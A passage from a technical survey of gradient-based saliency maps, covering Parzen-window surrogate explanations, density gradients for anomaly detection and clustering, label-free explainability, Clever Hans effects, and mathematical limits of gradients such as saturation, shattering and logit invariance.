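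All three surrogates switch from A to B at x = 1, so they agree on every label. The rule in step 4 therefore gives no basis for choosing between them, even though their slopes differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Labels determine where the boundary lies, but not how steep the probability is on either side.

### Choosing the width

On real data, some window widths reproduce more of the classifier's labels than others, and the best-fitting width is often narrow. A classifier that returns only labels is flat inside each class and jumps at the boundary, so the surrogate that copies it most closely is also nearly flat inside each class. Its gradients are therefore large at the boundary but close to zero in the interior, where the typical members of a class are.

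Baehrens and colleagues show this with a support vector machine trained on two-dimensional toy data in a unit square. The width that best fit the machine's labels, 0.00069, produced arrows along the boundaries and zero vectors inside the classes. With a width of 0.1, interior points also had arrows, which pointed to the other class. With a width of 1.0, as wide as the square, the arrows had only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way.

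The rearranged formula shows why two directions remained. When every window is much wider than the data, all the windows have nearly the same height, so the local averages are close to the overall averages of the two classes. Every input in class A then gets an arrow pointing from the average of A towards the average of B, and every input in class B gets the opposite arrow.

Adding a third point to the worked example, another B at −6, can turn the arrow backwards. The input stays at 0.5. With a width of 1, the new point is too far away to count, and the slope is still 0.393. With a width of 10, the average of the B points lies to the left of A, and the slope becomes −0.004. The arrow then points away from the nearest B and towards one more than four times as far away. The label test would catch this error, because the surrogate also gives the input a 0.64 probability of being a B.

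Baehrens and colleagues advise using a wider window than the best-fitting one when the interior is blank. This is sensible if the user wants an arrow at every point, but it weakens the only link between the surrogate and the classifier, which is that the width is chosen to make the surrogate agree with g. A user who widens the window to get more informative arrows is choosing the width partly by what they think such arrows should look like, and Baehrens and colleagues give no rule for how far to go. When a stray training example distorts the gradients, they suggest averaging the vectors over a small cube around the input. SmoothGrad later did something similar, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input.

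### Irises

The first demonstration used a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, with the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals. Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier to separate *versicolor* from the other two species combined. They put the measurements on a common scale, which also removes the problem of units, and used 100 flowers for training and 50 for testing. The classifier took a vote among the four nearest neighbours and got 8% of the test flowers wrong. The best-fitting surrogate had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

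The combination of petal length and petal width mattered more than the sepals. According to the explanations, a *setosa* is not a *versicolor* because its petals are smaller, and a *virginica* is not one because its petals are larger. Arrows from both groups point towards *versicolor*, which lies between them.

Like the triangle in the first section, the iris example is a good argument for explaining one input at a time. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful to the classifier, because the classifier got 97 of the 100 training flowers right, so the surrogate's points had almost the same labels as the botanists had assigned. A plot of the petals by species would show the same arrangement without any classifier.

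### Handwritten digits

The second demonstration had many more features, 256 per input, because the inputs were scanned digits of 16 by 16 pixels. The task was to tell twos from eights. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 47 twos and 53 eights. It made no errors on those and got 5% wrong on a test set of 100. The surrogate had a width of 10.25 and gave a different label from the support vector machine on 2% of the test digits.

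They added each explanation vector to its digit in equal steps and looked at the resulting images to see what the vector meant. For some of the twos in the training set, the vector showed the strokes missing from an eight, and adding them produced a recognisable eight. One training "two" was really a dash included by mistake, and its vector showed which parts to add and which to erase. Some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. On the test digits the vectors were fainter, and those for the eights mostly corresponded to erasing the digit and adding something at the bottom.

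Baehrens and colleagues conclude that the vectors show how to edit a digit to change its label. But they judged the images by eye and don't report how many edited digits the classifier relabelled.

A more serious problem is that the machine made no errors on the training digits, so its labels for them matched the human labels. For a given width, the surrogate would have been identical for any other classifier with no training errors, or if the human labels had been used without a classifier, because it consists of windows on those digits. Baehrens and colleagues also chose the width by cross-validation on the training digits, so the machine may have affected the test explanations only by determining which way each vector points.

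The formula also explains the missing strokes. For a two, m_other − m_same is a weighted average of eights minus a weighted average of twos, so it shows the strokes that an eight has and a two lacks, whichever pixels the machine relies on. A machine that used only a single pixel in the middle would produce the same picture, if that pixel were enough to label the training digits correctly.

### Same labels, same explanation

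According to Baehrens and colleagues, their method gives different explanations for classifiers that label the data differently, and exactly equal explanations for classifiers that agree on every label. They consider this behaviour reasonable.

Whether it is reasonable depends on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions is unfaithful, and the Parzen method can never fail in that way. It would also do well on fidelity, a common measure of the share of decisions that a surrogate reproduces, which was 98% for the digit surrogate. Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumption so that people could debate it, and they leave open whether it is valid.

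The assumption is hard to defend when two features are correlated. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that diagnose chest X-rays, one relying on signs of the disease and the other on how the patient is positioned. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, the two models return the same labels for every patient whose data anyone can collect. A Parzen explanation would therefore be the same for both, although a hospital would very much want to know which model it had bought.

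Suppose, for example, that a classifier uses only feature x₁, and that x₂ equals x₁ throughout the data. The labelled points are (0, 0) in class A and (2, 2) in class B. At (0.5, 0.5), with a window width of 1, the explanation vector is (0.21, 0.21). The surrogate assigns x₂ the same weight as x₁, although the classifier ignores x₂. If the classifier were differentiable, its true gradient with respect to x₂ would be exactly zero.

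Depending only on labels makes the explanation harder to fake. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that someone who controls a classifier can give it almost any gradient they like without changing its output on any real data. Real data usually fill only a thin slice of the input space. The outputs on that slice determine the gradient along it but not in the other directions, and there are far more of those.

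In one example, a bank decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so the bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision, because the added term is always zero. The gradient for gender, income and tax becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look negligible. A Parzen surrogate built from real applicants and the bank's decisions would still highlight gender, because the accepted and rejected applicants would still differ in gender.

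### More points, and why they may not be enough

When features vary together in the data, the natural remedy is to have the classifier label new inputs in which they vary separately. Baehrens and colleagues note that the classifier can in principle label an unlimited number of points. In the example with x₁ and x₂, adding the points (0, 2) and (2, 0), which the classifier labels A and B, changes the explanation vector at (0.5, 0.5) to (0.39, 0), and x₂ correctly drops out. The added points show how the classifier behaves when x₂ changes alone, which the original data could not show.

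With two features, this took two extra points. The number of combinations of feature values grows exponentially with the number of features, and the density estimate gets worse in the same way. Dividing each feature's range into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells for the four iris measurements and 10²⁵⁶ for a digit image, and the digit surrogate had 100 points. A narrow window then reaches hardly any other points, while a wide one averages over digits that have little in common. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the surrogate in high dimensions "needs to be done with care".

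If the extra inputs are images with random pixels, they look like static, and the classifier's labels for them may have little to do with how it classifies digits. Realistic inputs avoid this, but they bring back the problem of features that always occur together. The method also assumes that the inputs to be explained come from the same distribution as the points used to build the surrogate. Baehrens and colleagues point out that gradients taken directly from a model don't require this assumption. For data that drift over time, they suggest separating the stable part of the feature space from the rest.

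### When the gradient is zero

Blank explanations have two causes, which need different remedies. One is symmetry. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of three clusters side by side, with the middle one in a different class from its neighbours. At the centre of the middle cluster, the explanation vector is zero because moving left or right has the same effect. They propose using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the probability of the other class curves upwards most steeply.

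For example, put class A at 0 and class B at −2 and 2 along feature x₁, and give every point the same value of x₂. With a width of 1, the probability of B at the centre is 0.213, and its slope is zero in both features. The second derivative is 0.67 for x₁ and zero for x₂, so the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue lies along x₁. A move of 0.5 in either direction raises the probability of B to 0.295. The eigenvector correctly identifies x₁ as the feature that matters, but it can't give a sign, because increasing and decreasing x₁ both make B more likely. For an image with 256 pixels, the matrix of second derivatives has 65,536 entries.

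The other cause is a flat probability, as with the width of 0.25 in the worked example. Baehrens and colleagues note that second derivatives don't help there. They use wider windows instead and mention distance to the boundary as an idea for later work, though they expect it to take a lot of computation.

Gaussian windows allow a simpler fix, because the probability is never perfectly flat. Differentiating the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of p removes the factor p(1 − p) and leaves (m_other − m_same)/σ². For the width of 0.25, the slope is then 32 instead of 0.000004. This is the same step as using a network's logit instead of its probability. It restores the arrow's length but doesn't make its direction more reliable. With very narrow windows, each local average is close to a single point, so the arrow runs from the nearest example of one class to the nearest example of the other, and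 a single odd example can change its direction.

### Working from the classifier's own parts

Bley and colleagues rewrite the classifier itself as a small network instead of fitting a surrogate. For a support vector machine, the network has one linear unit for each pair of support vectors from opposite classes, which measures how far the input lies towards one vector rather than the other. The network then combines the units using smoothed versions of the maximum and minimum. Its output provably has the same sign as the machine's score at every input, so the two always assign the same label.

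If the machine has no constant term, the network's output simplifies to

g(x) = 2σ² × log(weighted sum of class-B bumps / weighted sum of class-A bumps).

This is a fixed multiple of the log-odds of a Parzen classifier. Unlike in the older method, the bumps, their weights and their width all come from the machine rather than from a fit to its labels. For the two points at 0 and 2, the output is 4(x − 1) for any width. Its slope is 4 everywhere, including at 0.5, where a narrow Parzen surrogate was flat, and at 4, where the raw score sloped the wrong way.

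Bley and colleagues tested this change without the further rules that their full method uses to pass the output back to the features. They computed gradient times input on the raw score and again on the rewritten network. In their removal test, the rewritten version ranked the features better on all 11 datasets. They did not include the Parzen surrogate in their comparison, so the results don't show how much accuracy it loses by using only labels.

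Nearest-neighbour classifiers can also be explained without a surrogate. With nine neighbours, the predicted class is the one whose fifth-nearest example is closer to the input, and Bley and colleagues use this fact to build a similar network. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) don't use gradients in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. They look for a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the label, or for the smallest change to the input that would alter it. Some versions of these problems are computationally hard, but they found that general-purpose solvers can compute the explanations in practice.

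These methods need the support vectors or the stored examples. Someone who can only send inputs to a classifier and read the labels has neither, so a surrogate is still the obvious way for them to get a gradient.

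## Saliency when there are no classes at all

Sometimes there is no classifier to explain and no labels to train one. A bank may hold a million card payments without knowing which were fraudulent, and a factory may have photographs of good bottles but none of broken ones. People still want to know why a payment looks unusual, or why a customer belongs to one group rather than another.

Parzen windows need only data points, so they provide a gradient even without classes. In the previous section they stood in for a classifier, and most of the doubts were about how the two might differ. Those doubts don't apply here because the density estimate is itself the model to explain, though it may still describe the data badly.

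### The gradient of a density

As in the previous section, let kᵢ be the height at x of the Gaussian window on data point xᵢ, with window width σ. Up to a constant factor, the estimated density p(x) is the average of these heights. Differentiating its log gives

∇ log p(x) = (m(x) − x)/σ², with m(x) = Σᵢ kᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ.

Here m(x) is the average of the data points, weighted by their window heights at x. The difference m(x) − x is the mean-shift vector, which points in the direction the density rises fastest.

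Suppose the data are two points, (0, 0) and (0, 2), the width is 1, and we want to know why (3, 0) is unusual. The window heights at (3, 0) are exp(−4.5) = 0.0111 and exp(−6.5) = 0.0015, so the nearer point gets 88% of the weight and the weighted average is (0, 0.24). The gradient is therefore (−3, 0.24). The first feature makes the point unusual, and lowering it would make the point more typical.

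*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives −log p(x) as an example score for how unusual a point is. The score's gradient is the one above with the signs reversed. The log matters because the density flattens out far from the data, where the unusual points are. At (3, 0) the gradient of the density is about (−0.019, 0.0015), and at (6, 0) its first entry is −0.00000005. Between the same two points, the first entry of the log's gradient goes from −3 to −6. Both gradients rank the features of any single point in the same order.

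The same vector can be used to sort data into clusters. The procedure, described in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (Carreira-Perpiñán, 2015), starts at a data point, moves to the weighted average m(x), and repeats until the point stops moving, normally at a peak of the density. Points that reach the same peak form a cluster.

The number of clusters depends on the window width. In the example, a width of 1 gives the density a single peak at (0, 1), halfway between the two data points, and a width of 0.5 gives it two peaks, almost exactly on the data points. Carreira-Perpiñán warns that the best width for estimating the density may not be the best for clustering, and advises trying a range of widths. Pal (2025), in *Convergence and clustering analysis for Mean Shift with radially symmetric, positive definite kernels*, finds that very wide Gaussian windows generally can't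 separate clusters, while other shapes, such as the Laplace window, sometimes can.

Widening the window also changes the explanation. At (3, 0) with width 1, the saliency map's entry for the second feature is 8% as large as its entry for the first. As the width grows, m(x) approaches the plain average of the data, (0, 1), and the ratio rises toward a third.

### Where the density gradient is blank

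At (0, 1), midway between the two data points, the gradient is (0, 0) for every width, so the map is blank whether the point is typical or unusual. With width 1, the point is at the peak of the density, which makes it the most typical point. With width 0.5, the density there is only 27% of its value at the data points, so the point lies in a gap between two clusters and its second feature makes it unusual.

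*Towards Explaining Anomalies*, by Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), discusses both problems. They consider the blank map at a peak unavoidable. At the centre of a single window, the density falls off equally in every direction, so there is no reason to credit one feature over another. They propose explaining a typical point by the data points around it, each scored by the height of its window at the typical point. For example, at (0, 0) with width 1, the data point there supplies 88% of the density and the other supplies 12%.

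They consider the blank map in the gap a real fault, because the point is unusual and the gradient doesn't show why. They also object that the gradient of a distance doesn't grow with the distance. This is a problem for Laplace windows, where a point ten units from the data gets the same gradient as a point one unit away. Gaussian windows avoid it because their log depends on the squared distance.

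Units matter here too, as they do for the weights of a linear classifier. If the bank records payments in cents instead of dollars, the amount will dominate every explanation.

### Rewriting the density as a network

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon's remedy is to rewrite the outlier score as a small neural network and pass the score back through it. They work with the one-class support vector machine, which keeps a subset of the training points uⱼ, gives each a weight αⱼ, and adds up their windows. The result has the same form as a Parzen density with unequal weights. For Gaussian windows, the network has two layers:

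hⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖²/2σ² − log αⱼ, and o = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ).

The first layer measures the distance to each stored point, and the second takes a smoothed minimum of those distances. The output is exactly −log of the weighted sum of windows. The minimum suits detecting outliers because a point is an outlier only if it is far from all the stored points.

To explain a score, the method first divides o among the stored points in proportion to exp(−hⱼ), so the nearest ones get most of it. It then divides each point's share among the features in proportion to their squared differences from x. (A correction applies for some weights, but not in the examples here.)

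For the query (3, 0), with width 1 and both weights set to 1, the distances are 4.5 and 6.5 and the score is 4.37. The first feature contributes 4.21 of this and the second 0.16, so the ranking agrees with the gradient. For the point in the gap, (0, 1) with width 0.5, the score is 1.31, and all of it comes from the second feature, whose gradient was zero. The feature scores measure contribution rather than sensitivity, and they add up to the output. But they lose the sign, so they don't show whether a feature is too high or too low.

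Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on two-panel images for which they knew the right answer. Normal images had a particular handwritten digit on the left and nothing on the right. When they put a second digit on the right, the relevance appeared only there, as it should. When they also replaced the left digit with one of another class, the method highlighted both panels. A simpler model, which fitted a separate variance to each pixel, largely missed the left panel.

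Kauffmann and colleagues also compared their method with the squared gradient on small photographs. Ordinary removal tests don't work for outliers, because blacking out a pixel can make an image even stranger. Instead, they removed each feature's differences from the stored points, starting with the highest-ranked features, and measured how fast the outlier score fell. Their method did better than the squared gradient.

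### Why a point belongs to its cluster

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to k-means, a common algorithm that represents each cluster by its centre μ and assigns every point to the nearest one. The evidence that x belongs to cluster c rather than cluster k is the difference between its squared distances to the two centres. The squared terms in x cancel, which leaves a linear function:

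hₖ = 2(μ_c − μₖ) · x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖².

The evidence for c against all its rivals is a smoothed minimum of the hₖ, so the nearest rival matters most.

With only two clusters, the plain gradient gives every member of a cluster the same map, whatever its values. If the centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the formula gives 20 − 8x₁ − 4x₂ as the evidence for the first cluster, so the gradient is (−8, −4) everywhere. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues instead use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it.

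They tried this on handwritten digits, with the clusters fixed in advance to match the ten digits. For a "3", the method highlighted two empty areas on the left side, where extra ink would turn it into an "8". They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with those of a reference image, the nearest one with no net evidence for the cluster, and measured how fast the evidence fell. It fell faster with relevance propagation than with the squared gradient or gradient times input, and fastest with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients had an advantage because it used the same reference image as the test, but searching for that image made it much slower to compute.

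Another experiment clustered messages from 20 mailing lists. The clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity score of 45%. But when two messages from different lists landed in the same cluster, the method highlighted "evidence" in both, along with words such as "court" and "warrant". Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues conclude that the clusters were meaningful despite the low score. The highlighted words are plausible, but the argument rests on a handful of messages.

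### Learned representations

Many networks now train without labels and turn each input into a representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers for other programs to use. The numbers have no individual meaning, so there is no obvious one to differentiate. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, build a single number from the whole list. If f is the network and x the input to explain, they define

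gₓ(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃),

where f(x) stays fixed and x̃ varies. An attribution method then treats gₓ like a class score and explains its value at x̃ = x. Each number in the representation counts in proportion to its own size, so inactive units contribute nothing. If the attribution method is linear in the model and its scores normally add up to the output, then the new scores add up to the squared length of the representation, minus a constant for the reference point.

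Differentiating gₓ at x gives half the gradient of ‖f(x)‖², so the plain gradient map measures only how each feature changes the length of the representation. For example, if f(x) = (x₂ cos x₁, x₂ sin x₁), then x₁ sets the direction of the representation and x₂ sets its length. The gradient is (0, x₂), so x₁ scores zero, although changing x₁ can completely change the representation. If a network rescales all its representations to the same length, the plain gradient is zero for every input. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem, because it compares the input with a reference whose representation can point in a different direction.

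Crabbé and van der Schaar tested several attribution methods on three networks trained on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They masked the features each method scored highest and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they masked random features, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three networks.

They then compared maps from four networks trained on the same digits. Three learned without labels, by copying images, removing noise from them or filling in missing parts, and the fourth was a classifier. The correlations between their maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, and switching from an unlabelled task to classification changed the maps about as much as switching between unlabelled tasks.

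Another approach is to make a separate map for each number in the representation. This seems most promising for networks trained to give each number its own meaning, such as an object's position or size. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 such networks on each of two datasets and found the individual maps hard to interpret. On a dataset of simple shapes, stronger pressure to separate the meanings made the maps *more* alike. This is likely because a network can compute both position and size from a shape's edges, so the numbers for both can depend on the same pixels.

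### Right for the wrong reasons

Researchers have since used explanations to find faults in unsupervised models that ordinary accuracy tests missed. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024 preprint; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues look for models that give correct answers for bad reasons. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) To explain why a network treats two different images, x and x′, as similar, they use relevance propagation to divide the product f(x) · f(x′) among pairs of image regions.

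PubMedCLIP is a network trained to match medical images with their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on its representations reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays, averaged over the two classes. On X-rays from the more varied of the two image sources, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier labelled 40% of the COVID-negative cases as positive. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID patients as similar because of text printed on the images.

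The maps showed that CLIP, a general network trained on images and captions, relied on a logo in the corner of photographs of garbage trucks, while the maps for SimCLR and Barlow Twins highlighted the truck itself. When the researchers added the logo to every test image, accuracy on types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP but barely changed with the other two. This result is better evidence for the maps than a sensible appearance, because they correctly indicated which network the logo would affect. Removing CLIP's most text-sensitive internal features brought its accuracy back to 85.0%.

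All three networks responded to the people in photographs of fish. On a balanced set of photographs that all contained people, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR. The accuracy of a network trained with labels also fell by 2 points, so part of the drop may be because these photographs are harder to classify.

Their factory example comes closest to the Parzen density. The model scores a product photograph by a smoothed minimum of its squared distances to photographs of good products, which is a multiple of −log of a Parzen density, plus a constant. The heatmaps covered the real defects but also a good deal of background. Splitting the scores by spatial frequency showed that the background part came mostly from pixel-level detail. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues then switched to a better image-resizing method that smooths out such detail.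 The model then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%, even though the images had improved. Blurring the inputs largely fixed the problem.

An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared heatmaps with hand-marked defects and found that every anomaly detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Each detector had different flaws, and combining the detectors reduced the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used relevance propagation rather than the plain gradient, so their results support explaining unsupervised models more than they support using the gradient to do it.

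## What mathematics shows about gradients as importance scores

When a heatmap highlights something odd, the method may have gone wrong, or the classifier may really rely on it. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that reliably separates these cases, so they turned to mathematics. If a function is short enough to write out, we can work out how its output depends on each feature and compare the answer with the gradient. Such arguments have exposed several limits of the plain gradient. They have also produced an impossibility theorem, which applies mainly to alternatives to the gradient.

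### Saturation

In a model with one feature x and the output f = 1 − exp(−5x), moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993. The slope falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1, where the curve has almost levelled off. The gradient is therefore smallest where the feature has raised the output most.

When a model's output levels off as one feature grows, the gradient can rank that feature below another whose removal would change the output much less. For example, the gradient of f = 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂ at (1, 1) is (0.034, 0.1), so x₂ ranks first. But setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 0.1, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 0.993.

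Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as an axiom that if an input and a reference differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. Gradients violate this axiom for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the outputs differ by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero.

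Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because its scores add up to the change in output between the reference and the input. For the one-feature curve at x = 1, the score is 0.993 with a reference of 0, 0.004 with a reference of 0.9, and −0.007 with a reference of 2. Each score is a correct comparison with its own reference, but the model doesn't determine which reference to use. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one where the output is near zero.

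Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path with a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. According to the theorem, only methods that add up gradients along some path always give identical scores to networks that compute the same function, give zero to features the function ignores, give a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of their scores, and produce scores that add up to the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

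Methods that average over several paths meet the same conditions but can disagree with Integrated Gradients. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features from reference to input one at a time and averages over every order, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

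A defender of the plain gradient can answer that the axiom is a requirement for measures of contribution, because it presupposes a reference. As a measure of sensitivity, 0.034 is correct, since a small change to x at 1 has little effect. The gradient also depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function give the same map for the same input. Some rival methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, lack this property. The gradient therefore helps someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, but it doesn't help a doctor who asks what made a classifier so confident, because the gradient of the class probability is smallest when the classifier is most confident.

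### Jumps

A gradient can also change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. The network in the earlier worked example computes f = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Moving from (0.6, 0.59) to (0.6, 0.61) raises its output only from 0.81 to 0.82. But x₁ − x₂ turns negative and the first rectifier switches off, so the gradient goes from (4, −1) to (1, 2), and the top-ranked variable changes from x₁ to x₂.

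A function's curvature is the rate at which its gradient changes. If the function is smooth, its gradient changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved. This bound fails across the kinks in a rectifier network, where the gradient jumps between linear pieces that have no curvature themselves.

Replacing each rectifier with the smooth function log(1 + exp(10s))/10 removes the jump in the gradient. The gradients at the two points become (2.57, 0.42) and (2.42, 0.57), so x₁ ranks first at both. But these are the gradients of a different function, whose output at the first point is 1.00 instead of 0.81.

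*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most modern architectures use smooth functions in place of rectifiers. Exact jumps in the gradient are therefore mostly a problem in older designs. But a smooth network's gradient can still change almost as fast where the curvature is high.

Depth makes the problem worse, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points for untrained networks with a single input and 200 rectifiers per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

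"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that in a plain rectifier network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. Each input switches on half of the rectifiers in a layer, but only a quarter are on for both, so each layer halves the share of active paths through the network that the two inputs have in common. After ten layers the correlation is 1/1024.

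Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When these are combined with a standard rescaling of each layer, the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth, to about 0.1 after 100 layers. The proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so the figures can't be applied directly to a trained classifier.

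Trained image networks produce speckled maps, and researchers disagree about why. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the speckle encodes real features of the model or comes from the limitations of the method. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that it comes from the network. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded their rectifiers were, and found that sharper rectifiers gave gradient maps with more fine detail, on average, for all three kinds of image they tried. They also prove that, for data where neighbouring features are similar, such as images, fine detail in the map reflects sharp changes in the network's function.

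If they are right, SmoothGrad's map is tidier because it describes a smoothed substitute for the network. The same doubt applied to the Parzen surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the resulting "explanation gap" by comparing the amount of fine detail in the two maps. This measure is rough because two maps can have the same amount of fine detail in completely different places.

An unstable map can still be faithful. If a network responds differently on the two sides of a kink, an accurate map of its sensitivity has to change there too. But a single map can mislead someone who doesn't know that the ranking reverses a tiny distance away. Comparing maps for several slightly altered inputs would reveal the reversal. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately alter maps while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

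### Training for smoother gradients

If the speckle belongs to the network, the obvious remedy is to train a different network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function. They show that its gradient obeys

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

The map is therefore stable if the weights are small and H has little curvature. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but it suggests training them to have small weights and little curvature.

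Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to a training image that does the most harm, then trains the network on the altered image. Feature-map smoothing blurs the grids of values inside the network. They put a blurring filter after the first convolutional or residual block, mixed the blurred grids, and added the result back to the originals.

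They tested the combination on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNette). The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images and the "output instability" of the plain gradient, which is high when the map changes a lot but the logits barely change.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
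| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, strongly on the first two datasets and slightly on ImageNette. It also made the maps change less when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing reduced the change further. But adversarial training increased output instability on every dataset. Smoothing reversed most of that increase on two datasets and almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still had the lowest output instability on every dataset. The smoothed networks did no worse than ordinary ones in a removal test.

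Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three kinds of network for 20 images, without knowing which network had produced which map. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one.

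These ratings measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The students trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two on both datasets. They praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement about the photograph. The method also can't explain a classifier already in use, because it replaces that classifier with another one.

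### Freedom in the logits

Saliency maps usually use the gradient of one logit, but a network's predictions depend only on the differences between its logits. Suppose f in the worked network is the logit of one class, a second class has a logit of 0, and an added third feature, x₃, affects neither logit. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the first class has a logit of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92.

Adding 10x₃ to both logits doesn't change any probability for any input, because the factor exp(10x₃) appears in every term of the softmax and cancels. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (4, −1, 0) to (4, −1, 10), so x₃ goes from the lowest score in the saliency map to the highest.

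Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the class probabilities. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't change either. They conclude that the gradient of a single logit may contain no information about how a network tells classes apart.

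However, real gradient maps often follow the outlines of objects and are not arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating each logit as the log of a density, up to a constant. On this reading, a classifier contains a hidden model of what the images in each class look like, and the logit gradient points towards more typical members of the class. This is the same kind of gradient as the one computed from Parzen windows in the previous section. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that maps look sensible when the hidden density is close to the true one.

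They tested this by training four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training, the second had an extra term that pulled the hidden density towards the data, the third had a term that pushed it away, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random images, followed each network's gradient to raise the logit of a chosen class, and used a separate classifier to label the results. It recognised the intended class in 59% of images from the ordinary network, 73% from the one pulled towards the data, 16% from the one pushed away and 80% from the one with the gradient penalty.

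The maps followed a similar pattern, clearest for the network trained with the gradient penalty and the one pulled towards the data, and noisiest for the one pushed away. In removal tests, the two clearest sets of maps ranked pixels for the *ordinary* network better than its own gradients did. This fits the idea that the structure in a map partly describes the images rather than the classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret do not know why ordinary training should produce a good hidden density, or why the gradient penalty worked so well without aiming at one.

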